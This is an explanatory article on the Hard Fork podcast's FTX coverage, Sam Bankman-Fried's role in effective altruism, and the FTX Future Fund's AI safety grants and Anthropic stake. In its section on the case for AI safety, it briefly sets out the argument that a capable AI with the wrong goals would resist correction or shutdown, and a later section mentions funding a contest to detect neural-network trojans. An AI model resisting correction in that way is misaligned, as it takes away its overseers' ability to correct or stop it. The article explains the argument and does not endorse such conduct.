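# Hard Fork, the FTX collapse and effective altruism's ties to AI safety

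## What were Hard Fork, FTX and effective altruism in late 2022?

Kevin Roose and Casey Newton hosted Hard Fork, a weekly technology podcast of The New York Times, from October 2022 to September 2026. FTX was an exchange where customers bought, sold and stored cryptocurrency. It filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, five weeks after the podcast's first full episode. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who is serving a 25-year sentence for fraud, had been one of the largest donors to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how money and work can do the most good. By then, many people in the movement ranked AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, among their top causes, so FTX's collapse also damaged that field.

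### The podcast

Roose joined the Times in 2011 to write about Wall Street banks, left for a few years and came back as a technology columnist. In 2020 he hosted Rabbit Hole, an eight-episode audio series on internet radicalization. Newton had been a reporter at The Verge, a technology news site, before he started the newsletter Platformer. In *Leaving The Times*, his farewell to the paper, Roose recalled that their first pitch was for a three-host chat show about crypto, meme stocks and the metaverse. It was called "Not Gonna Make It", a taunt that crypto enthusiasts used against people who had not invested. The Times turned it down. Then Kara Swisher, a veteran technology journalist, gave up her Times podcast, and the paper gave Roose and Newton her feed, which still had subscribers. Their first title was taken, so they chose another piece of crypto jargon, "hard fork", which means a change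 to a blockchain's rules that makes the old and new versions incompatible and may split the chain in two.

Newton (2026), in *What was Hard Fork?*, dated the show's pitch to 2021 and wrote that he and his co-host had expected to cover efforts to rebuild the internet on the blockchain. By launch, the crypto market was already falling. The trailer came out on September 27, 2022, and the first full episode on October 7. An episode on October 21 asked who should control generative AI. FTX still looked healthy to outsiders then, and ChatGPT's release was more than a month away, so the hosts did not turn to AI because FTX had collapsed. The show covered FTX in November. Newton wrote that he is still haunted by the fear that, if they had started a little earlier, Bankman-Fried would have come on as a guest and "beguiled us".

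OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and within months the hosts had devoted the show almost entirely to AI. Newton says Roose's long conversation with an unruly version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, in February 2023, brought AI safety into the mainstream. The exchange did get a great deal of attention, but Newton is Roose's friend and business partner, and his judgment is generous. The podcast format suited a subject with so much uncertainty. Roose told Longform, a podcast about journalism, that print pieces feel definitive, whereas on a podcast the hosts can admit they don't know what to make of something and come back to it in a month.

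Roose expected the show to end in August 2026, but Newton wrote his farewell on September 17, the day before the final episode. On September 16, NPR (2026) had announced the hosts' next show, Machine Gods, which would run twice a week from October and reach public radio stations in early 2027. The new show had started by October 22. According to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026), the hosts call their approach "AI realism" and mean to take warnings of catastrophe from AI lab employees seriously, but say they have always resisted being "doomer journalists". Newton also discloses in his columns that his fiancé works at Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models. Bankman-Fried had invested $500 million in Anthropic.

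### FTX and Alameda Research

Bankman-Fried founded Alameda Research, a trading firm that bet on crypto prices with its own and borrowed money, in 2017. In 2019 he opened FTX, an exchange where other people traded, which WSB-TV describes as once the second-largest in the world. An exchange holds its customers' deposits, runs the market and can see everyone's orders. A trading firm profits from any advantage it can get in that market, so putting both under one owner creates an obvious conflict of interest. People had noticed this before the collapse. In September 2022, BNN Bloomberg (2022) compared the arrangement to the New York Stock Exchange and Citadel Securities, a giant trading firm, having the same owner. Disclosure rules and custom discourage such ties in traditional finance, but crypto had not developed either.

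Bankman-Fried falsely told the public that Alameda got no special treatment and that FTX kept customers' deposits separate from company money. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York wrote in *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison* that he had colleagues change FTX's code so that Alameda could withdraw practically unlimited amounts from the exchange, whatever it had deposited. Billions of dollars of customers' money went to Alameda this way and was then used for investments, real estate, political donations and repaying Alameda's debts.

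The debts explain much of the timing. Crypto prices crashed in the spring of 2022, and lenders began asking Alameda to repay them. The crypto critic Molly White, in *Annotated*, her commentary on Bankman-Fried's account of events, put Alameda's hidden credit line at $65 billion. She also quoted a complaint by the US commodities regulator, which alleged that Alameda lacked the liquid assets to repay its lenders in May and June and drew much more heavily on FTX customers' funds to do so. If the allegation is correct, the shortfall existed about five months before the public learned of it.

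### Ten days in November

On November 2, 2022, the news site CoinDesk published details of a leaked balance sheet in *Divisions in Sam Bankman-Fried's Crypto Empire Blur*. The article reported that Alameda had $14.6 billion of assets at the end of June, much of it in FTT, a token that FTX had issued and that gave holders discounts on trading fees. *Binance to sell FTX token holdings*, published by The Block, listed $3.66 billion of "unlocked" FTT and $2.16 billion of FTT held as collateral, together about 40% of Alameda's assets.

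This was alarming because the price of FTT depended on confidence in FTX. Alameda could not sell billions of dollars' worth without driving the price down, so the tokens would have sold for far less than the figure on its balance sheet. If confidence in FTX slipped, FTT would fall, Alameda would be poorer, and its lenders would be in trouble. The largest lender turned out to be FTX, which had lent Alameda its customers' deposits.

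On Sunday, November 6, Alameda's chief executive, Caroline Ellison, said the leaked document was incomplete. Later that morning Changpeng Zhao, who ran the rival exchange Binance, announced that it would sell its FTT. Ellison offered to buy the tokens. Customers rushed to withdraw, and Bankman-Fried told his staff that about $6 billion had left in 72 hours. FTX did not hold enough of its customers' assets to pay everyone who asked, and on November 8 it stopped most withdrawals.

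On November 8, Binance signed a non-binding letter of intent to buy FTX's international business. It withdrew the next day, citing what it had found in FTX's books as well as reports that FTX had mishandled customers' money. By November 10, industry figures were telling Fortune (2022) that the private stakes Bankman-Fried's companies held would probably sell for "pennies on the dollar". On November 11, FTX, Alameda and more than a hundred affiliated companies filed for bankruptcy, and Bankman-Fried resigned as chief executive.

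### The criminal case

Police in the Bahamas, where FTX had its headquarters, arrested Bankman-Fried in December 2022. Ellison and two former FTX executives, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, pleaded guilty and testified against him. In November 2023 a New York jury convicted him on all seven counts, two of wire fraud and five of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, securities fraud, commodities fraud and money laundering. Prosecutors said he took more than $8 billion from customers, $1.7 billion from FTX investors and $1.3 billion from Alameda's lenders. On March 28, 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years, out of a possible 115, and ordered him to forfeit more than $11 billion.

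Bankman-Fried has since defended himself largely by arguing that the investments were good and everyone would have got their money back. DW's *Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years over FTX fraud* (2024) reported that the court rejected his claim at sentencing that customers would not actually lose money. Courthouse News' *Second Circuit denies Sam Bankman-Fried's bid to overturn FTX crypto fraud conviction* describes a similar argument on appeal, where he complained that the trial judge had kept evidence of this from the jury. His examples included the Anthropic stake, which he said came to be worth between $1 billion and $1.4 billion.

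The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, upheld Sam Bankman-Fried's conviction and the forfeiture on June 12, 2026. According to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026), the court reasoned that prosecutors did not have to prove he meant anyone to lose money, because the fraud was complete once he moved customers' money to Alameda, even if he sincerely believed he could return it. The judges accepted that many victims "may be made whole" but thought this did not affect the forfeiture, which the law bases on what the defendant gained.

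Bankman-Fried has two routes left, a presidential pardon and Supreme Court review. He applied for the pardon in the week he lost his appeal, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026), and asked the Supreme Court to take the case on September 10, 2026. Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* gives the two questions as whether evidence of victims' losses belongs in a fraud trial of this kind and whether the forfeiture is constitutional. His lawyer, Jeffrey Fisher, argued that if losses are irrelevant to guilt, prosecutors should not have been able to tell jurors about them, according to a CNN report excerpted by Slashdot's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Former Crypto Billionaire, Appeals His Conviction* (2026). News outlets had reported no ruling by early December 2026, and the conviction stands.

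### Effective altruism and the case for AI safety

Effective altruism took shape in Oxford between about 2009 and 2011, around the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. They founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to charities they judge effective. The movement draws on the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 argument that if you can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, you ought to do it, however far away the victims are. Effective altruists added the practice of comparing charities. Some charities do many times more good per dollar than others, so where people give can matter more than how much.

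The same habit applied to careers produced *earning to give*, which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the income. For example, a graduate who could work for a charity at $50,000 a year might instead become a trader at $300,000 and donate half, enough to pay three charity workers. Somebody nearly as good would probably take the charity job, whereas the next person in line for the trading job would probably not donate $150,000 a year. The argument is weaker if the job itself does harm, if people's commitment fades as they get rich, or if charities are short of talent rather than money. By 2015, 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organization, was saying that only a small share of its readers should earn to give for the long term.

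*Longtermism* is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. MacAskill made the case for a general audience in *What We Owe the Future*, published in August 2022, three months before FTX failed. The premises are that future people count morally, that there could be very many of them, and that people alive now can affect how their lives go. Much of the argument's force comes from multiplying small probabilities by large numbers of people. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, a project that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in 100,000 saves 80,000 lives in expectation, meaning the average weighted by probability. If a trillion people would otherwise live in the future, the figure is about ten million. Critics reply that nobody can estimate such tiny changes in probability, and that a big enough guess about the future will outweigh any present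 need.

Effective altruists worry that AI may be the most likely cause of an irreversible catastrophe. They argue, roughly, that companies may build systems that exceed human abilities in all areas within decades, and that nobody knows a reliable way to give such a system the goals its makers intend. On this argument, a capable system with the wrong goals would have reason to resist correction, since being switched off would stop it from achieving them, and humanity might not get a second try. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in ten from AI, one in thirty from engineered pandemics and one in a thousand from nuclear war, which he presented as rough personal estimates. Effective altruists also look for neglected problems, where an extra dollar does more good, and very few people worked on AI risk in the 2010s.

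Effective altruists disputed those steps, and many continued to give to malaria prevention or farm animal welfare. People can also believe AI is dangerous without accepting the rest of the argument. In 1965, long before the movement existed, the mathematician I. J. Good was writing about machines that design better machines. Someone who thinks the danger is a few decades off can worry about it purely for the sake of people already alive.

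### Bankman-Fried's place in the movement

Bankman-Fried was a physics student at MIT when he met MacAskill in 2012. He cared about animal welfare and was thinking of working on it directly, but MacAskill suggested earning to give instead. He went to Jane Street, a Wall Street trading firm, and gave away about half his salary. In 2017 he left, worked briefly for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and set up Alameda with other effective altruists. Several of them quit in 2018 after disputes over how he ran the firm, but this did little harm to his reputation outside it. 80,000 Hours held him up as an example of earning to give, and by 2022, after estimates of his fortune had peaked at around $26 billion, he was the best-known example.

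The movement's only other funders on Bankman-Fried's scale were the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who gave through the foundation Open Philanthropy. Most of Bankman-Fried's wealth was in shares of his own companies and tokens like FTT, so his promised donations depended on FTX surviving. His main vehicle for longtermist giving, the FTX Future Fund, had started only in February 2022.

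Bankman-Fried was also unusually willing to gamble, and he defended this on altruistic grounds. He argued that a second billion dollars adds little to a rich man's comfort but can do about as much good as the first if he gives it away, so a donor should care about the average outcome and hardly at all about the risk. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether he would accept a 51% chance of doubling the world's value against a 49% chance of destroying it, and whether he would keep accepting the same bet. He was broadly willing. Each round raises the expected value by 2%, so ten rounds raise it by about 22%, but the chance that anything is left by then is about one in 840.

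Most effective altruists would refuse that bet, and MacAskill's book warns against doing harm because a calculation seems to favor it. The jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, not of taking risks, and it is hard to establish from outside how far his philosophy led him to commit it. But he had told the public that his business was a way to raise money for good causes, so when it failed, people examined those causes too.

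## How did Hard Fork cover Bankman-Fried and the collapse?

Hard Fork covered the collapse as an ongoing news story in at least four episodes between November 11 and December 16, 2022. Most of these episodes also covered Elon Musk, who had just bought Twitter. This section relies on the notes The New York Times published with each episode and on what the hosts wrote elsewhere, not on transcripts. The notes contain only a short summary, some guests' names and a list of links, so they show what an episode was about but not what Roose and Newton said.

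### The four episodes

The New York Times' *A Verified Mess* (2022) came out on November 11, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. The 53-minute episode covered Musk's warnings to Twitter's staff about the company's finances, FTX's "spectacular collapse" and Meta's decision to lay off 11,000 people, about 13% of its workforce. The episode notes list no guest. They link to Times articles on Binance's agreement to buy FTX, on the alarm among crypto investors, and on whether this was crypto's version of the Lehman Brothers failure, which deepened the 2008 financial crisis. The notes also mention a Twitter staff meeting on Thursday, November 10, so they were written after Binance had dropped the deal. They are useful as a reading list, but it would be unwise to treat them as a careful summary of the conversation.

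A week later, The New York Times' *A Hard Fork in the Road* (2022) opened with FTX. Its half-comic summary mentions a balance sheet with an apology in it, an in-house coach who worried that FTX's executives were "undersexed", and the billions of dollars of customers' money still at risk. The show notes again name no guest. Three of their five links concern FTX. They lead to an article about the coach, George K. Lerner, who said the collapse had shocked him; an interview in which Bankman-Fried told the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine how he planned to restore faith in crypto; and Bankman-Fried's messages with Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox. The rest of the episode covered Musk's ultimatum to Twitter's employees, who had to click "yes" to join an "extremely hardcore" company or take severance.

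By December 2, the story had moved to the end of the show. The New York Times' *Elon's Two-Day War with Apple + How to Beat an A.I. Censor* led with Musk's claim that Apple had threatened to remove Twitter from its App Store, which he called a misunderstanding after meeting Apple's chief executive. The guest, Times reporter Paul Mozur, explained how protesters in China were getting around censorship. Bankman-Fried got one line, about his "bad month", and one link, to the interview he had given at the Times's DealBook Summit two days earlier.

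Bankman-Fried's arrest made him the lead story again on December 16. For The New York Times' *SBF Arrested + 2023 Predictions + Your Questions Answered*, the hosts brought on David Yaffe-Bellany, who covered crypto for the paper. The linked reporting covered the arrest, the judge's refusal of bail, the prosecutors' accusation of widespread fraud, and the "unprecedented" lack of record keeping that FTX's new chief executive, John J. Ray III, said he had found. In the rest of the episode, the hosts answered listeners' questions and made predictions for 2023. They predicted more bosses imitating Musk, a crackdown on TikTok and "the end of homework as we know it", presumably a reference to ChatGPT, released 16 days earlier.

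### What Bankman-Fried told Kelsey Piper

The messages linked on November 18 are the most directly relevant to effective altruism. Piper wrote for Future Perfect, a section of Vox that had received money from Bankman-Fried, and she had interviewed him earlier in the year. A few days after the bankruptcy, she sent him questions on Twitter. To her surprise, he answered, and she published screenshots the next day.

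White's *The FTX trial, day eleven* reproduces the main exchanges. Piper asked whether "the ethics stuff" had been mostly a front, and whether people like you if you win and hate you if you lose. Bankman-Fried answered "yeah", then added that this wasn't all of it, "but it's a lot". He said his public support for regulation had been "just PR" and that regulators make everything worse. When she brought up his claim that FTX never invested customers' deposits, he insisted it was factually accurate, but agreed that this was only because, technically, Alameda had invested them.

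People immediately disagreed about what Bankman-Fried had confessed to. In *Sam Bankman-Fried Admits the "Ethics Stuff" Was "Mostly a Front"*, a short report for the technology site Futurism, Al-Sibai took him to mean that his effective altruism was less than sincere, as did many readers on social media. In *Kelsey Piper's recent interview of SBF*, a long discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, several members of the movement pointed out that Piper had just asked about his earlier statements that there are things you should not do even for a good cause. On this reading, he was disowning those limits (don't lie, don't steal) but may still have believed in the goal.

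The narrower reading fits the order of the messages better, but it is hardly more comfortable for effective altruists. If Bankman-Fried never cared about the cause, he used the movement to improve his reputation, and its members were among the people he fooled. If he did care and thought the usual rules didn't bind him, he is an example of a danger that critics of the philosophy had long described. One forum member argued that a person can sincerely want to improve the world and also be a liar who accepts no limits on his own conduct. Another commenter thought Bankman-Fried had said only that the public forgives winners, and nothing about his own ethics.

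There is also reason to doubt Bankman-Fried's account, since he had good reasons to prefer looking cynical or careless to looking like a thief. He told Piper that each step had seemed reasonable in isolation and that he saw the total only when he added it up. But according to a news report quoted in the forum discussion, Ellison had told Alameda's staff that she, Bankman-Fried, Singh and Wang all knew where the money to repay its lenders came from.

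After the article appeared, Bankman-Fried asked Piper to take it down and tweeted that he had been talking to "a friend of mine". Vox replied that, apart from the earlier interview, the two had interacted directly only a few times, years before, through overlapping social and professional circles. Some forum members still thought her casual tone had misled him. Piper replied on the forum that she had explained the rules for speaking on the record to him before their first interview. She said she had also emailed him from her work address before publishing to say she was writing about what he had told her. He wrote back and did not object. She conceded that she had been less careful with him than with most people because about $10 billion was missing. She also wrote that she shared many of the movement's values but that protecting it was not her job.

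At the trial in 2023, Bankman-Fried's lawyers tried to keep the messages from the jury, partly by arguing that they were offhand remarks to someone he considered a friend. The prosecutor Danielle Sassoon replied that if he thought he was talking privately to a person he trusted, he was probably telling the truth. Judge Kaplan admitted the messages.

### Effective altruism in the notes

None of the four sets of notes mentions effective altruism, the FTX Future Fund or AI safety. The only explicit reference to AI is "A.I. censor" in the title of the December 2 episode, which is about China.

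This is weak evidence about what the hosts discussed. The November 18 episode runs 47 minutes, or about 7,000 words at an ordinary speaking pace, while its summary has about 40 words. The notes to all four episodes also leave out Alameda Research, the firm that received the customers' money, though it is hard to explain what happened to FTX without mentioning it. They could likewise have left out a discussion of effective altruism, the movement that received some of the donations.

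The hosts linked to an article about Bankman-Fried's ethics, and a month later they had a guest who had written about the philosophy behind them. Paul (2022), writing for the media watchdog FAIR, quotes Yaffe-Bellany's May 2022 profile of Bankman-Fried, which traced his "pragmatic style" to parents who had studied utilitarianism and noted his admiration for Peter Singer as the intellectual father of effective altruism. The notes do not show whether any of this came up on the podcast.

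### The dispute over the Times's reporting

By the time Yaffe-Bellany came on Hard Fork, other journalists had been criticizing his newspaper articles for a month, above all his November 14 interview with Bankman-Fried. Matt Novak of Gizmodo complained that the interview showed Bankman-Fried through a "gauzy lens" and left doubtful claims unchallenged. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected to soft and passive language that hid who was to blame. Paul thought the May profile had been just as indulgent.

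Kuttner (2022), a co-founder of the magazine The American Prospect, made the most detailed case. The Times had written that trouble in either FTX or Alameda had shaken the other because of the way they were set up. Kuttner replied that customers could not get their money because Bankman-Fried had illegally used it for his own trades. He also objected to an article by Yaffe-Bellany that questioned the effectiveness of Gary Gensler, the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission and an early skeptic of crypto. The article quoted an accusation against Gensler by Tom Emmer, a Republican congressman, but left out that Emmer had taken $11,600 from FTX employees and had led a letter pressing Gensler to back off. The Republican campaign committee that Emmer ran had received another $2.75 million from an FTX executive and the company's political action committee.

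The criticism of the language is easier to make after a conviction than it was in November 2022, when prosecutors had not yet charged anyone and the Times had legal and professional reasons not to call Bankman-Fried a criminal. Pixel Envy's *New York Times Runs Bizarre Softball Article on FTX's Sam Bankman-Fried* accepts that his legal jeopardy may explain the thin answers, but argues that the reporter should at least have told readers he was dodging. Kuttner also says The Wall Street Journal explained the illegality in a similar article at about the same time, which is awkward for the Times. Kuttner's complaint about Emmer does not depend on hindsight, because readers needed to know about the donations whatever the courts later decided.

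Another charge against Yaffe-Bellany looks weaker. In the interview, Bankman-Fried could not explain why he was tweeting the word "What" and then single letters. Some critics, including Pixel Envy, believed he was timing new tweets to hide the deletion of old ones, and that Yaffe-Bellany had missed this. According to The Fine Print's *Will Sam Bankman-Fried Show Up for Next Week's DealBook Summit?* (2022), others called that theory debunked.

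Coverage of Bankman-Fried varied within the Times, and the paper treated him as the rest of the business press did. Semafor's *The media loved Sam Bankman-Fried. It hated Brian Armstrong* mentions an earlier Times article warning that Coinbase, the exchange Armstrong ran, was losing ground to "nimbler competitors like FTX and Binance". Fortune put Bankman-Fried on its cover in August 2022.

People also argued about whether The Times should have interviewed Bankman-Fried at its DealBook conference, where a ticket cost $2,499. The Times had announced him as a speaker before FTX failed and kept him on the program afterward. When The Fine Print asked about this, Naseem Amini, a spokesperson, said the paper's events were "live journalism" and that it did not pay the people it interviewed. The Fine Print also mentioned the complaints about Yaffe-Bellany's article but published no reply to them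 from The Times.

Michigan Public (2022) reported that on November 30 Bankman-Fried told the columnist Andrew Ross Sorkin that he was deeply sorry and "didn't try to commit fraud on anyone". Sorkin read out a letter from a customer who asked why Bankman-Fried had stolen his life savings. He also challenged Bankman-Fried's claim that Alameda was a wholly separate company by pointing out that its staff had lived with him in the same penthouse. *Andrew Ross Sorkin's Interview of Disgraced Sam Bankman-Fried Was Journalism Masterclass*, a Mediaite opinion piece, praised Sorkin's questioning. Roberts (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried's big interview was a train wreck*, agreed that the questions were tough and blamed the audience, which laughed along and applauded at the end.

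White was less impressed. In *Everything Sam Bankman-Fried is doing*, she argued that he was choosing his interviewers, including Sorkin, and turning down the people best able to challenge his answers, so that he could recast himself as a naive young man who had lost track of some money. She still thought it was useful to have him talking on the record, and prosecutors' later use of the Piper messages supports that view.

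These complaints cannot be assumed to apply to the podcast. Hard Fork linked to Times articles and had Yaffe-Bellany on as a guest, but the notes do not show whether Roose and Newton questioned that reporting or repeated it.

### Newton's later doubts

In a parenthetical aside in his farewell column, nearly four years after the collapse, Newton said he feared Bankman-Fried would have "beguiled" him and Roose in an interview, though that interview never took place. He was doubting his own judgment and Roose's. He does not address the criticism of the Times's coverage in the column, and he speaks warmly of the reporters who came on the show.

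The fear is reasonable. Bankman-Fried could still have come on in the show's first month, so the late launch protected the hosts less than Newton implies, and more experienced crypto reporters had believed him. Roberts, who wrote Fortune's cover story, later admitted that he had not seen through Bankman-Fried, who had "told us a story we wanted to hear." Roberts's editor, Alyson Shontell, said she was proud of the cover.

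Newton seems not to have written a Platformer column about FTX in late 2022, so his 2026 remark is his clearest published statement of how he looks back on Bankman-Fried. He says nothing about effective altruism in it.

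## What did FTX money pay for in AI safety, and what happened to it?

FTX money reached AI safety through a few tens of millions of dollars in grants and a $500 million investment in Anthropic. Most of the grants came from the FTX Future Fund, which lasted less than nine months.

### How the Future Fund worked

The FTX Future Fund opened at the end of February 2022 as part of the FTX Foundation. It announced at launch that it planned to give away at least $100 million that year and thought it could give up to $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Bankman-Fried was the main donor. The other large contributors were Ellison, Wang and Singh, who later testified against him.

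Nick Beckstead ran the fund. According to the EA Forum's *Nick Beckstead*, he had overseen much of Open Philanthropy's work on global catastrophic risks before he joined the FTX Foundation in November 2021. The launch team also included Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and William MacAskill, and Avital Balwit joined by June. The team listed the safe development of AI among its interests, along with preventing pandemics, economic growth and relations between great powers. When a reader asked about priorities, the staff replied that the list was in no particular order and that they disagreed about the ranking, though they had "a more robust interest" in neglected existential risks such as AI than in growth.

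The staff wanted to learn how to give away very large sums well, so they tried several methods at once. Their favorite was *regranting*, in which they gave more than 100 people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to spend on projects those people chose. They thought people across many fields would know of promising work that a small staff would miss. Staff checked each proposal for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually decided within 72 hours. By mid-June, though, more than half of the regrantors had not made any grants.

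The fund also ran a three-week open call, which drew more than 1,700 applications. It accepted 69, or 4%. Staff had hoped to attract technology founders from outside the movement, but most of the applications they liked came from effective altruists or people already working on these problems.

Staff chose another 25 grants and investments themselves. These came to $73 million, or 55% of the total by June, so a very small team still decided where most of the money went. In AI, however, regrantors made 60 of the 76 grants and supplied roughly half the money.

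Finally, in September 2022, the fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its views on AI. One such view was that if anyone built artificial general intelligence by 2070, there was a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of it and, as a result, go extinct or permanently lose most of its potential. The fund collapsed before the contest's deadline.

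### The AI grants

By June 2022 the FTX Future Fund (2022) had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. It classed 76 of them, worth $20 million, as AI. These made up 29% of the grants but 15% of the money, because they averaged about $260,000, compared with about $600,000 for the rest.

The largest AI grant it described was $5 million to Ought, a research organization building Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. Ought was interested in supervising AI by having people check the steps of a system's work as well as the final answer. Cornell University got $1.5 million for the mathematician Lionel Levine and his students to work on the theory of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The ML Safety Scholars Program got up to $490,000 to teach machine learning and safety to as many as 100 students over nine weeks. AI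 Impacts got up to $250,000 to repeat a 2016 survey that had asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people.

Many of the grants were much smaller. The fund put up $50,000 in prizes for a competition to detect "trojans", hidden flaws that make a neural network suddenly change its behavior under certain conditions. It also gave more than 20 university students between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer research and study, mostly in AI safety.

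Some grants are hard to classify. The Federation of American Scientists received $1 million for work on both high-skill immigration and AI policy. Lightcone Infrastructure received $2 million to run LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, and to maintain offices for effective altruist organizations. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which MacAskill had co-founded, received about $14 million for conferences, student groups and online resources. Some attendees of those events went on to work in AI safety, and others on poverty or animal welfare.

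The fund classified $34 million of its grants as "effective altruism". Counting all of it as AI funding would raise the AI share from 15% to 41%, which is surely too high. Fortune (2022) also noted that the fund gave substantial sums to groups with close ties to its board.

The fund kept making grants over the summer and reported total awards of $160 million by September 1. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of the field's donors, used the fund's grants database to estimate that about $32 million had gone to AI safety by August, which would be 20% of the September total. Both dollar figures may include money that grantees never received. EA Forum's *Future Fund* puts the grants actually made at around $100 million, and unpaid promises probably explain part of the gap.

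### The stake in Anthropic

FTX's investment in Anthropic was about 16 times as large as the fund's AI grants. Unchained reports that Bankman-Fried bought 8% of the company for $500 million in 2021 through Clifton Bay, an FTX subsidiary. Anthropic announced the funding round in April 2022. Whether this counts as money for AI safety is debatable, because Anthropic does a lot of safety research but also builds and sells some of the most capable AI models, and some AI risk advocates think that makes the danger worse.

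FTX had received shares in Anthropic, which its bankruptcy estate could sell without asking Anthropic to return anything. In March 2024 the estate agreed to sell two-thirds of the stake for $884 million. According to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*, a company linked to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment fund, was the largest buyer and bought nearly $500 million worth. Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's old employer, bought nearly $100 million worth. After selling the rest, the estate had received roughly $1.3 billion in total, some $800 million more than FTX had paid.

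The shares have since become far more valuable. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate's Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) calculated the figure in its title by applying FTX's 7.84% holding in 2024 to a hypothetical valuation of $1.5 trillion. This overstates what FTX would own today because Anthropic has issued new shares since 2024. Shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, Grigera Naón (2026) used a much lower figure for the buyers' likely gain in *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*. The investment was excellent by either estimate, which helps explain why Bankman-Fried complained on appeal that the jury had not heard about its success.

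### Unpaid promises and returned grants

All five members of the Future Fund team resigned on November 10, 2022, the day before the bankruptcy. In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the fund. They expected many promised grants to go unpaid.

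Grantees who had already received their money worried that they might have to pay it back, even if they had spent it in good faith on salaries. US bankruptcy law lets an estate sue to recover payments that an insolvent company made in the two years before it filed, if the company got nothing of comparable value in return. Charitable grants are an obvious target for such claims, and the Future Fund had operated entirely within those two years.

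The Alignment Research Center is a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI systems under control. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), it announced that it would set aside its $1.25 million grant without waiting for a claim, because the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It called this a particularly straightforward decision, since it had spent little of the grant and had other donors. Doing the same would have been much harder for a student who had already lived on a stipend for six months.

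The center also kept the option to reconsider if customers unexpectedly got their money back. In October 2024 the bankruptcy court approved a plan to pay most of them about 118% of what their accounts had been worth in dollars when FTX failed. Crypto prices had risen so much by then that many would still have done better by keeping their coins.

The estate pursued larger recipients. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed in late 2023 to pay $26.8 million, the full amount its British and American branches had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. In October 2023 the estate also asked the bankruptcy court for permission to demand records from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, concerning $6.5 million it had received from FTX between May and September 2022.

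Other donors offered some emergency help. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost FTX funding, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, offered fast grants. Nonlinear, a small AI safety organization, offered up to about $10,000 to people in urgent need. But Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments while it worked out how selective to be, so even groups that had never taken FTX money found it harder to raise funds.

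### How much funding AI safety lost

The *Overview*'s figures allow a rough estimate of how much AI safety funding the Future Fund would have supplied if it had survived. In 2023, the year after the collapse, Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker, $4 million, for a total of $80 million. If the Future Fund had repeated its $32 million that year, it would have supplied 29% of the four funders' combined total. If it had kept up its early pace for a full year, it would have given more than $60 million, or over 40%.

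The field probably lost between a quarter and a half of the philanthropic money it could have expected in 2023. The higher figure assumes that Bankman-Fried's fortune was real, but most of it wasn't. These estimates exclude spending on safety research inside AI companies, which the *Overview* estimated at about $32 million a year.

New donors made up only a little of the shortfall at first. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* described four new funders that planned to give a combined $8.5 million to $9.7 million in a year, and it was unclear how much of that was additional money. By 2024, however, AI safety funding had reached $111 million by the *Overview*'s count, including $64 million from Open Philanthropy.

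Growth since then has been much faster. The figures for individual funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice because funders give to one another, and the 2026 total includes $1 billion that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has allocated to catastrophic risks in general. The bulletin also uses a broader definition than the *Overview*, which accounts for part of the increase from 2024. Even if these totals are much too high, the Future Fund's $32 million would be a small part of the field's budget today.

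The field still depends heavily on Moskovitz and Tuna, the main funders of Coefficient Giving, which accounts for 72% of the 2025 total. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, which Tallinn would once have funded alone. The largest new funder is the OpenAI Foundation, which is expected to give $250 million in 2026. It owns a large stake in OpenAI, so researchers who take its money may find it awkward to criticize the company.

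### Warnings about Bankman-Fried

Within days of the resignations, former Alameda employees were arguing on the Effective Altruism Forum about what people in the movement had known. Kerry Vaughan, who had friends at the firm in its first months, wrote that most staff had been unhappy with Bankman-Fried's leadership by 2018. He listed extreme risks, poor controls on moving money and failing to keep investors' money separate from Alameda's. He also wrote that Bankman-Fried had registered the company in his name alone, although his co-founders expected to share ownership.

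Someone who had left Alameda at that time disputed parts of this account and said there was "no elaborate conspiracy". Another former employee largely supported it and remembered telling at least a handful of people that Bankman-Fried belonged in jail, but conceded that the listeners probably took this as exaggeration. This former employee had also heard that others took their concerns to leaders of the movement, but was not present when they did.

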